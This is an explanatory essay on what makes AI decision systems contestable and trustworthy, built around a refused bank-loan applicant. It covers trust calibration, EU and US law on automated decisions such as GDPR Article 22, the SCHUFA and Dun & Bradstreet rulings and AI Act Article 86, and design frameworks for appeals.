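# Contestable and trustworthy AI systems: what the two properties require and how they are measured

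## What do "contestable" and "trustworthy" mean when said of an AI system?

An AI system is contestable to the degree that the people it affects can challenge its decisions or its workings and have errors corrected. It is trustworthy for a stated use if its qualities, and those of the organisation that runs it, would justify relying on it for that use. Both properties matter most where organisations use machine learning models (programs that derive their rules from records of past cases) to make or shape decisions about individuals, as lenders, employers and schools now do.

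Suppose a bank uses such a model to score loan applications. The model uses features such as salary, age and existing credit to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate falls below a threshold it has chosen. The bank refuses a woman for this reason, and she believes the refusal is wrong. She is the decision subject, the person whom the decision concerns. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. Its loan officer, who reads the model's output, is the user. Anyone who re-examines the refusal because she has contested it is a reviewer.

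"Wrong" can mean several things here. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the bank cannot observe whether she will repay, so it has to infer this from features that merely correlate with repayment. The refusal may be wrong because she would have repaid. It may also be wrong because the bank misjudged what her features warranted, perhaps by storing an incorrect salary or fitting a poor model. Any lender that uses a threshold accepts in advance that it will turn away some people who would have repaid.

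### Explanation, recourse and oversight

With an explanation, she would learn why the model's output went against her. A common kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a loan that would have been approved had the applicant's income been $5,000 higher. If the bank sent her that explanation, she would understand the refusal a little better, but she might still have nobody to write back to.

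Having the information to challenge a decision and having a way to appeal it are separate requirements, as two cases recounted in *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) show. A Houston school district used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and ended some of their contracts on that basis. The company behind the system treated its method as a trade secret, and the teachers persuaded a court that they lacked the information to mount a meaningful challenge. In the second case, the researcher Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users. Most of the platforms let users appeal the removal of a post, but people who tried complained of missing instructions, getting no reply, and never reaching a human being. Some of them may really have been dissatisfied with the outcome, but leaving an appeal unanswered is a defect either way.

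Recourse is advice on what a person could change about herself to get a different decision next time. The $5,000 sentence works well as recourse because the applicant can look for better-paid work and apply again. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, an applicant seeking recourse accepts that the refusal was correct and tries to change both her ability to repay and the decision, whereas one who contests it maintains that she would have repaid all along and looks for evidence to get the decision corrected. Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative and contestation as adversarial, because a bank may have little interest in helping her find an error that could expose it to liability.

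Good recourse can even mislead someone who should be contesting the decision. Suppose an applicant earns $42,000, but a clerk has entered $32,000. The model would have approved her at $37,000, so the bank tells her that another $5,000 would have been enough, which is correct based on its records. She then tries to raise her income to $47,000, even though her real salary is already high enough, because the advice doesn't reveal the error in her file.

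Human oversight means that the bank's own staff watch the system and can step in. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, calls it a fundamental safeguard against inappropriate judgements that machines make about people. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) requires that the person who intervenes have both the competence and the authority to change the output. A bank could meet this standard with a senior officer who checks every fiftieth refusal and reverses the bad ones. That would catch some errors, including ones that no applicant would have noticed. But the applicant has no way to get her file included in the check, and even if it is included, the officer never hears what she would have said about her salary. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest in European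 data protection law is more than a right to human intervention, and also more than a generic objection to the result.

### How "contestability" came into use

An early use of the word was in *Designing Contestability*, a 2017 paper by Tad Hirsch and colleagues on machine learning in mental health, where it concerned expert users. Lyons and colleagues describe the aim of this line of work as letting experts explore a system interactively and feed corrections back to it, which would lead to better decisions. At the bank, this would be a tool that let the loan officer change an input, see how the score changed and flag a score that looked implausible. The applicant would benefit only indirectly, through the officer's better judgement. Mulligan and colleagues also wrote about professionals in *Shaping Our Tools*, with clinical decision support as their case. They argued that contestability has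 advantages over transparency and explainability, the two usual remedies for opaque systems, and is better at keeping professionals actively engaged with the tools they use.

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) examined the right to human intervention that data protection law gives people subject to automated decisions. It was unclear whether the right covered only decisions made without human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. The right also had practical limits, because people might lack the information they needed to use it and the intervening human might have biases of their own. Almada proposed "contestability by design", which makes the means of contesting a decision a requirement at each stage of a system's life. At a minimum, according to a passage that Lyons and colleagues quote, users and third parties must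 be able to effectively seek human intervention in a given decision.

Lyons and colleagues then suggested separate names: "designing for contestability" for interactive tools for expert users, and "designing for contestation" for the ways decision subjects can appeal. They doubted that decision subjects should always interact with the model. For many decisions, enough information and a working appeal process might serve better. The distinction has lasted better than the names, and more recent authors generally say "contestability" when writing about decision subjects.

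### A broad and a narrow definition

Kars Alfrink and colleagues use the broad definition, in which a system is contestable if it stays open to human intervention throughout its lifecycle, from design to use. In the 2023 formulation that Huang and Grote quote, contestability protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decision-making through a procedural relationship between decision subjects and the humans who control the system. Alfrink and colleagues have also turned this definition into a design framework. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, uses much the same idea and says explicitly that it is not limited to one-to-one appeals. At the bank, the broad definition would cover a consumer group's pre-launch objection to the use of postcodes, an officer's power to override a score,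 and a refused applicant's request for review.

Two papers from 2026 define contestability much more tightly. Huang and Grote require that the decision subject receive information that can serve "as a basis" for a demand to revoke the decision. They use revocation as shorthand for remedies that include review, correction and a rerun of the procedure. For Freiesleben and colleagues, contesting means identifying evidence to challenge a decision and potentially overturn it. Huang and Grote count information as sufficient if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to set off a review. Freiesleben and colleagues set a stricter standard. They look for evidence that ought to make the bank reverse its decision by its own standards, and they build a formal scale of how strong such evidence is. The applicant's payslip for $42,000 would pass either test. A statement that the model was highly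 uncertain about her might win her a review without settling what the review should conclude.

Huang and Grote give a practical reason for defining contestability narrowly. The information that justifies using a model on a whole population, such as its error rate or a comparison of its results across demographic groups, can be quite different from the information one applicant needs to dispute a refusal. They call the first concern justification and think research on explanations will go better if it keeps the two separate. Freiesleben and colleagues add that contestability has lacked the formal definitions and large technical literature that recourse has, and they blame much of this neglect on the lack of a clear definition.

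The broad definition leaves it unclear what the bank owes this applicant. A bank could consult widely, document its model and let officers override decisions, and so be open to intervention at nearly every stage, yet still send a form letter to an applicant whose salary it has recorded incorrectly. Strictly speaking, the bank would then fail one element of the definition, the relationship with decision subjects. But the definition has many elements, and institutions have the least incentive to provide this one.

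The narrow definitions have larger gaps, some of which their authors acknowledge:

- Information changes nothing unless somebody has to act on it. Huang and Grote say "as a basis" precisely because success also depends on background conditions such as legal guardrails.
- For simplicity they assume a fully automated decision. If the loan officer has the last word, the applicant also needs to know what the officer did with the score, and a sound score can still lead to a bad decision.
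- Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes about the decision maker's own norms. Within their framework she can argue that the bank misjudged her chance of repaying, but not that its threshold is too strict.
- A fault that runs through the whole model may be invisible in any single case. If the model undervalues self-employed income everywhere, each refusal can look like a close call. Lyons and colleagues make this point about contestation generally and suggest audits by third parties as the better instrument for systemic bias.

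The opening sentence above defines contestability in terms of challenge and correction. Like the broad definition, this covers a system's workings as well as its decisions, and like the narrow one, it includes getting a decision changed. Under this definition, a payslip and a reviewer with the power to act on it are both parts of contestability.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The vocabulary of trust is older and comes from the study of people. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Someone who trusts in this sense expects the other to do something that matters to her, even if she has no means of checking on them or controlling them. They mainly wanted to separate trust from things that resemble it, such as predictability and cooperation. A manager who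 always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful boss would punish any betrayal. They also distinguished willingness to take a risk from taking it. Mayer and Davis later restated this as a difference between trust and its outcomes, the various kinds of risk-taking in a relationship.

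John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work is the usual reference for trust in automation. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) traces most current usage in AI to it and notes that the core logic still comes from research on trust between people. That logic only partly fits AI, because Mayer and colleagues meant their definition of trust for a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. They tied trust to perceptions of ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability applies fairly well to software, but benevolence and integrity do not, as Haritz and colleagues observe, because a scoring model has no good or ill will toward anyone. This is one reason to include the people who run a system when judging its trustworthiness. Unlike its model, a bank can behave well or badly when it sets the threshold and answers complaints.

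Trust in an AI system is an attitude, a person's expectation that the system will serve them when its failure could harm them. Reliance is observable behaviour, such as following the system's output or delegating a task to it. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify relying on the system, and governments and standards bodies have drawn up various lists of them. One of these qualities is reliability, which is how consistently the system does its task correctly under the conditions of its use.

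Much research blurs these distinctions. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found "trustworthiness" used both for an objective attribute of a system and for a person's perception of that attribute. They found that researchers also conflated the two in measurement. Some gave participants rating scales or recorded how often they agreed with the AI, which measures something about the participants, while others computed technical metrics, which measure something about the system. The reviewers consider the theory linking the two kinds of measurement underdeveloped. Their sample covers only two venues, though one would expect papers there to treat the distinction more carefully than usual.

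At the bank, trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the others. A loan officer may trust the model because the vendor's demonstration impressed her, although it was trained on data from years of easy credit and now misjudges a good share of applicants. If bank policy sends every large loan to a committee that never sees the score, her trust does not lead to reliance on the model for those loans. Another officer may distrust the model but follow it because management penalises overrides. Staff may also leave a carefully tested model unused because they remember a poor predecessor. An observer who knew only how often officers followed the score could not tell whether they trusted the model, and would learn little about whether it was trustworthy.

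### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. Haritz and colleagues credit the term to Lee and See. Overtrust is confidence the system does not warrant, and undertrust is the rejection of a system that is safe and reliable. An officer who overtrusts the bank's model accepts its refusals of people who would have repaid and its approvals of people who will default. One who undertrusts it relies on her own judgement even where the model is more accurate.

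The right level of trust can differ between applicants. If the model is nearly always right about salaried employees but does little better than guessing on the self-employed, an officer who trusts it equally for both will trust it too much or too little for at least one group. Haritz and colleagues infer that calibration requires a reasonably accurate mental model of when a system succeeds and where it fails, and is therefore largely a matter of learning. That seems right, but the officer may not need to understand the model's inner workings. In the standard approach that Huang and Grote describe, reliability is based on a model's track record, which experts can establish and pass on to others even if the model is opaque. An officer who has error rates for each type of applicant could be well calibrated without knowing how the model produces the score.

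A well-matched level of trust also does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 applications right, and an officer follows it 90 times and overrides it 10 times. Her rate of reliance matches the model's accuracy. If she overrides the model's ten mistakes, she makes no errors. If she overrides ten correct recommendations instead, she makes 20 errors, twice as many as the model alone. Appropriate reliance is the skill of following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and it depends on telling individual cases apart.

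### Why the two properties are discussed together

Trustworthiness concerns whether errors are rare and risks are under control, while contestability concerns what happens when an error occurs. Some errors are unavoidable, because a model that predicts repayment from a handful of features cannot foresee a lost job or an accident. If a bank decides 95 per cent of applications correctly, 500 out of 10,000 applicants get a wrong decision. Some of them were approved when they should have been refused, and they will not complain. The others were wrongly refused, and the bank's overall accuracy does not correct the decisions made about them.

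A system can also be contestable without being trustworthy. A bank with an excellent appeals process and an unreliable model would leave its customers to find the model's mistakes. Huang and Grote point out that developers and deployers must show that a model is reliable, whereas in contestation the decision subject must detect the error. Someone who never suspects that her file contains the wrong salary will not contest the decision. So a high degree of contestability is a poor substitute for getting decisions right, even though many authors, including Yurrita Semperena, count contestability as one of the principles of trustworthy AI.

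Unless policy decides for her, the loan officer chooses whether to rely on the model, and calibrated trust helps her choose well. The applicant has no such choice. She could perhaps have gone to another lender, but once she has applied, she is vulnerable to the model whether she is willing or not. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, so her vulnerability alone is not trust. She can, however, contest the decision. Research on trust has concentrated on other groups. Of the 43 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, 20 studied trust among a system's users and 12 among citizens, while the rest covered developers, designers, practitioners and public administrators. Decision subjects do not appear as a separate group.

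## When does the law give a person the right to contest an AI decision?

In the European Union, the refused applicant's right to contest depends largely on how involved the bank's staff were in the refusal. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A refused loan is almost certainly significant enough, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

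It is harder to tell when a decision is "solely" automated. Article 22 applies if the bank's software refuses everyone below the threshold, but not if a loan officer reads the score, studies the file and makes up her own mind. An officer who clicks "confirm" on every refusal is somewhere in between, though European data protection authorities have said in guidance that token involvement does not take a decision outside the article.

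A bank may still automate the whole decision if the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. A lender would probably rely on the contract, but might find it hard to show that the processing is necessary. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* summarises a 2025 case in which the EU's highest court found that data collected by a rail company were not necessary for the transport contract because they were not objectively indispensable to it.

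Scholars used to disagree about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke, a dispute reviewed in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022). The court has since read it as a prohibition, in the SCHUFA case described below. The bank therefore needs one of the permitted grounds before it starts, whereas under the other reading it could automate freely until somebody objected.

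### What the applicant can demand under the GDPR

If the bank relies on consent or a contract, Article 22(3) requires it to let the applicant at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and "contest the decision" (text as reprinted by DATUREX, a German data protection firm). When a statute authorises the automation instead, the safeguards are those in that statute.

The GDPR lists the right to contest a decision separately from the right to human intervention, which supports Sarra's view that contesting is something more. An officer who reopens an applicant's file without hearing from her has intervened, and one who reads her letter and files it away has let her express her view. Contesting presumably requires someone to deal with her objection. Bayamlioğlu's *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* treats the right as a due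 process provision with concrete implications for transparency, since a person can hardly dispute a decision without knowing its basis.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives a person some of the basis for contesting a bank's decision. She can ask for the personal data the bank holds about her. If the decision was automated, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the significance and expected consequences of the processing under Article 15(1)(h), according to the intellectual property firm Inventa.

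If the problem is a salary entered as $32,000 instead of $42,000, her most useful right may be the right to have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16 of the GDPR. But Article 16 doesn't expressly require the bank to reconsider the loan once the salary is corrected, so she would still need to contest the refusal.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit information agency that supplies lenders with credit scores. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts a case in which a lender refused credit to a consumer on the basis of such a score. The consumer asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the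 European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

Producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, according to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). This applies when the third party receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted, the applicant could seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how the score was produced, while the credit agency that did know would owe her nothing under Article 22. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret the article.

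*ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (Heuking, 2023) explains that the consumer had not yet won, because the German court still had to examine whether national law contained a valid exception for such scoring. It also reports a second ruling from the same day, that private credit agencies should not keep data on a person's discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register does. The second ruling may be more practical for some refused applicants, because it lets them object specifically that the agency should already have deleted the record.

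The rights of the applicant in the running example depend a good deal on where the bank got its model. If the bank buys scores from an agency and follows them closely, she has Article 22 rights against the agency even if a loan officer signs the refusal. The judgment does not directly address a bank that builds its own model. It would be odd if a lender could avoid the ruling by doing its own scoring, but a bank could argue that a score passed between two of its own departments is only a step towards a decision. The court also set no numerical threshold for "strongly".

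### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the bank has to explain

SCHUFA settled who owes the applicant an explanation in cases of that kind. It left open how much the explanation must contain, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out. That question came up in Austria, where a telecom company refused someone a mobile phone contract after the credit scoring agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria gave them a negative score, according to Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*.

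An Austrian court had already found, in a final decision, that the agency had infringed the GDPR. According to a CJEU press release, the agency had not provided meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least had not sufficiently explained why it could not. When the customer tried to have that decision enforced, the court handling enforcement could not tell what the agency had to disclose. The court appointed an expert and eventually referred the matter to the CJEU.

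In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending them the algorithm would not meet this requirement, because a complex formula explains little to most people. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

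That suggestion closely resembles the counterfactual explanation, which would not by itself reveal the clerk's mistake to the applicant. But the ruling also requires that she be able to understand which data the bank used. If this means she sees the $32,000 figure, she can check it against her payslip.

The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. Section 4(6) of the Austrian Data Protection Act, which datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes, generally excluded access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The court rejected such a blanket exclusion. An organisation that believes the information is protected must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure,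 in which the judge or authority examines the material in private. So the bank cannot simply refuse, as the company behind the Houston teacher evaluations did. However, the applicant may have to rely on an official to spot an error in material she never sees.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New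 application dates high risk AI system rules*).

Because Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", a loan applicant can ask what part an AI system's score played even when a loan officer took the final decision and the score was one consideration among several. This is the main thing the article adds. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and a contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that its practical impact may be limited because it is overshadowed by the GDPR.

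An explanation also leaves the refusal in place. Article 86 gives no right to human review or to contest the decision, and it imposes no duty to reverse it. A bank that accurately explained that the score was decisive and that low income was the main element would have done all the article requires. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, describes the explanation as often a prerequisite for exercising other rights, such as claiming compensation or taking legal action. That seems right, provided the applicant has another right to exercise.

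It is hard to establish when a person can use Article 86 of the AI Act. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to recital 40 of the official text on EUR-Lex, it keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date but moves Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product legislation.

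Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Omnibus did not postpone it. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A loan applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies to credit scoring because Annex III lists it. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

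A transitional rule seems to strengthen the bank's reading somewhat. Under the amended Article 111(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), when a high-risk system was already on the market before Chapter III's starting date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Recital 39 extends this to later copies of the same type and model. So a bank that keeps using an unchanged scoring model from 2025 might not owe the applicant an Article 86 explanation even in 2028. But lenders do refit their models, and it is unclear whether a refit counts as a significant design change. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

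### Online platforms have a duty to reverse

EU law defines the right to contest a removed post more clearly than the right to contest a refused loan. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms other than the smallest must run a free electronic complaints system. Users can complain for at least six months after a platform removes or demotes their content, stops them earning money from it, or suspends their account. People who reported content can also complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds to conclude that the original decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse that decision without undue delay.

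Article 21 also lets users take the dispute to an outside settlement organisation that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform bears the costs if it loses. The organisation normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision does not bind either side, although both must engage in good faith, and the user can still go to court.

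A person whose video a platform has removed therefore has a complaint route, a rule on when the platform must reverse its decision, and a second opinion from an outside body. The loan applicant has no equivalent under Article 22(3), even though she probably has more at stake. One likely reason is that platforms make huge numbers of these decisions and base them on their own published terms, which a reviewer can check them against.

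### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for new Articles 22A to 22D to replace Article 22, and Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the old article as repealed in the UK version. The general prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise a bank may automate a significant decision if it tells the applicant about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. She keeps much the same rights to object afterwards, but can no longer argue that the bank should not have automated the decision at all. The rules apply to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". This wording deals better than the EU text with the officer who always clicks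 "confirm", but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

In the United States, a borrower's most dependable rights come from two laws from the 1970s that apply regardless of how much of the decision a machine made. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she can dispute an entry in her credit report, and the reporting agency must generally investigate within 30 days and correct or delete what it cannot verify. This right to dispute covers errors in the report but not the lender's judgement, so it does little for an applicant refused because of a poor model.

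Some states have gone further. As enacted, Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered decisions in which AI was a substantial factor, including lending decisions. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to state its principal reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. This would have given applicants a nearly complete procedure for contesting a decision. The legislature then postponed the start date to 30 June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite the law, so the 2024 wording shows what legislators thought workable but may not match the rights a borrower in Colorado has today.

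California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules give people notice, access to information about the decision and a right to opt out. A business can generally avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The underlying statute also exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law, so the rules may do little for a borrower who is refused a loan. California's September 2026 measure on firing employees by AI alone would not help her either.

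### Should the law say more about review and remedy?

Suppose the applicant meets every condition for contesting the decision, and a bank officer opens her file in response to her objection. Article 22(3) does not specify how he must review it. He could consider the application afresh, including her payslip, or merely check that the model computed the score correctly from the data on file. In the second case he would confirm the refusal, because the model correctly processed the $32,000 figure on file. The GDPR requires the bank to report what it has done about a request, in most cases within a month, and she can complain to a regulator, go to court or claim compensation for an infringement. But whichever she chooses, someone would still have to decide what a proper review would have been.

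There are decent reasons for leaving this open. Article 22 covers loans, job applications, phone contracts and welfare payments, and a standard of review that suits one may be wrong for another. A duty to reverse wrong refusals would also need a legal test for whether a refusal was right, when nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Lawmakers may reasonably hesitate to order a bank to lend. General wording can also remain useful for longer. More precise wording on "the logic involved" might well have required disclosure of the algorithm, which the CJEU later recognised as useless to most people.

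Until a court rules, people like the applicant are at a disadvantage, because the bank in effect chooses the standard by which it reviews itself and has little reason to choose a strict one. Rulings come slowly. The Vienna court referred the Dun & Bradstreet case in February 2022 and received an answer in February 2025, which covered only what the customer was entitled to know. Few people will litigate for years over a phone contract, or even a loan. Careful deployers suffer too, since they cannot be sure the appeals process they have paid for is adequate.

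On balance, there are good reasons for the law to use open terms about the substance of decisions, but the reasons for doing so about procedure are rather weak. The Digital Services Act and California's rules indicate that legislators can specify who reviews a decision, what power the reviewer has and what triggers a reversal, without dictating what the right decision is. For example, a rule could require a lender to decide again whenever an applicant shows a material error in her file, such as a wrong salary. That would be enough to deal with the error without changing the lender's threshold or model.

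## What must be built so that a decision can be contested?

A bank can properly reconsider a refused application only if it kept the figures it used, has somebody free to look at them, and can still change the outcome. It has to arrange most of this before any applicant complains. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) compiled a framework of five features that a system should have and six practices that the people who develop and run it should follow.

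| Feature | Who mainly uses it | What it could be at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers, to limit what the system can do alone | An outside body runs a second model on each application, and a person examines the cases where the two disagree |
| Interactive controls | Staff, and sometimes decision subjects | The loan officer can override a score or add context, such as a recent promotion |
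| Explanations | Decision subjects | A letter gives the reasons for the refusal and the lending rule behind them |
| Intervention requests | Decision subjects and people acting for them | The applicant asks a person to review the refusal |
| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and outside parties | Error rates and technical documents let a consumer group examine the model as a whole |

The practices follow the life of the system. Under "ex-ante safeguards", developers assess likely harms before they build anything and settle what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable and what kind of review is necessary. While they choose data and design the model, they let the people it will affect argue over those choices. Alfrink and colleagues call this an "agonistic" approach, meaning it treats disagreement as useful and does not try to settle every dispute in advance. Quality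 assurance involves testing and several rounds of feedback before launch, then watching for unfair results and learning from appeals after deployment. Risk mitigation, which is mostly teaching people what the system can and cannot do, continues throughout, as does oversight by third parties such as regulators and civil society groups.

Alfrink and colleagues based the framework on a literature review. They searched for papers published between 2016 and 2021, followed up references and citations, and ended with 19 papers. They marked every passage that described something a designer could act on, then grouped similar passages and named the groups. Of the 19 papers, 14 support human review and intervention requests, 13 support explanations and only two support built-in safeguards. These figures count recommendations, so even a widely recommended measure may still fail. Alfrink and colleagues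 acknowledge that many of the papers did not rest on tested interventions, and they did not test the framework themselves. They expect it to hold up well in local government, where they do much of their own fieldwork, but it might be harder to apply to a commercial lender.

### One contest from start to finish

The contest begins when the bank tells the applicant that a model influenced the refusal and that she can challenge it. The bank therefore needs a record of which decisions the model influenced, including those an officer signed. Without notice, she will probably assume that an officer judged her case, and she may write back about her plans for the money when the problem is a figure she has never seen. Even if the bank sends a notice, she may overlook it. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) showed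 interviewees a mock letter from their city that mentioned an AI system near the end and pointed to a website for details. The interviewees then read a sheet of these details, and a few admitted that they would not have bothered to look at them outside the study.

A person contesting a decision also needs to know the reasons for it. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) uses a refused loan to separate explanations from justifications. If the bank says it took an applicant's age into account, that helps explain the refusal but does not justify it under anti-discrimination law. A justification would tie her age to the bank's policy, for instance that borrowers must be of legal age and finish repaying before they retire. So the bank needs a written lending policy as well as software that can identify the main factors behind a score. If it has only the software,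 the applicant can learn that her income counted against her, but she has no written rule to check the decision against.

She then asks to see the data, which EU law entitles her to do. The bank must have stored the inputs exactly as the model received them, along with the model version and the threshold in force that day. Alfrink and colleagues recommend much the same and add that even a simple internal log could be a huge improvement. If the bank keeps only her current customer record, and someone has since corrected her salary from $32,000 to $42,000, nobody can see why the bank refused her. If the bank has also replaced the model or lowered the threshold, rerunning her application may produce an approval without showing whether the original refusal was wrong. Storing the source of each figure also helps, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the $32,000 came from the bank's clerk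 or from a credit agency that may be sending it to other lenders.

To send in her payslip, she needs a channel that leads to this stored record, which in practice means a case number and staff who open cases. The channel should also accept more than one kind of objection. A web form with a single box for "incorrect data" would suit this applicant, but Dignum and colleagues list several other arguments a person might raise: the bank chose the wrong rule, counted grown-up children as dependants, or approved someone with the same characteristics. They think that computer-aided handling of disputes would require a strict list of admissible arguments, and that people should be able to contest the list too.

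Amsterdam added a channel of this kind late. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) describes the city's camera cars, which photograph number plates so that software can check whether drivers have paid for parking. It became clear only after the first deployment that some circumstances, such as unloading at the kerb, might warrant an exemption. The city then added a human check before each fine and a web page where drivers can see the photographs and object. A deployer can evidently add review and a channel after deployment, though this presumably worked only because the city had kept the photographs.

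The payslip now reaches a reviewer, who needs time, the authority to overrule the refusal, and access to more information than the model had. Without these, he can only repeat the model's calculation. Dignum and colleagues propose, in work still at an early stage, treating the review as a formal exchange of arguments. Here, it would go roughly like this. The bank first claims, without giving a reason, that it should refuse the loan. The applicant denies this, so the bank must give a reason, which is that her income of $32,000 is below the threshold. She can dispute either the reasoning or the income figure, and she disputes the figure. The bank points to its file. An argument from recorded facts is normally the strongest kind, but she can still challenge it by showing that the record is wrong, which her payslip does. If the bank has no stronger argument left, she wins the appeal.

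If she wins, there has to be a remedy, or she ends up with a corrected file and no loan. Alfrink and colleagues mention a new decision, reversal and compensation. The bank needs a way to reopen a closed application, and perhaps to honour the interest rate it was offering when it refused her. It also needs to know whom it told about the refusal.

The last step is to correct the system. Whenever a challenge succeeds, someone must record why and tell the people who can fix the cause. Here the fix might be a check that compares typed salaries with uploaded payslips, plus a search for other files with the same mistake. If the bank skips this step, the next applicant has to find the error herself. Alfrink and colleagues also mention feeding challenges back into the model's training. This seems riskier, since the people who contest are unlikely to be typical of everyone the model gets wrong.

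### What decision subjects say they need

The steps above come mostly from scholars' reasoning, but Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each read the mock letter, which accused them of letting their home illegally and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The underlying system, which Amsterdam had designed but not deployed, estimates how likely it is that a reported home is an illegal holiday let.

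All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers gave them a common type of technical explanation, a list of weighted features in which the street code contributed +3.87 and an anonymous tip-off +2.5, but it didn't satisfy them. One said that a probability could rest on a thousand things and asked for concrete reasoning: "Don't give me these numbers." Interest in how the system worked depended on what people could do with the information. Those who knew little about AI mostly had no use for it, while those with experience in AI fairness wanted details of the model and its development because they could see how to turn these into objections.

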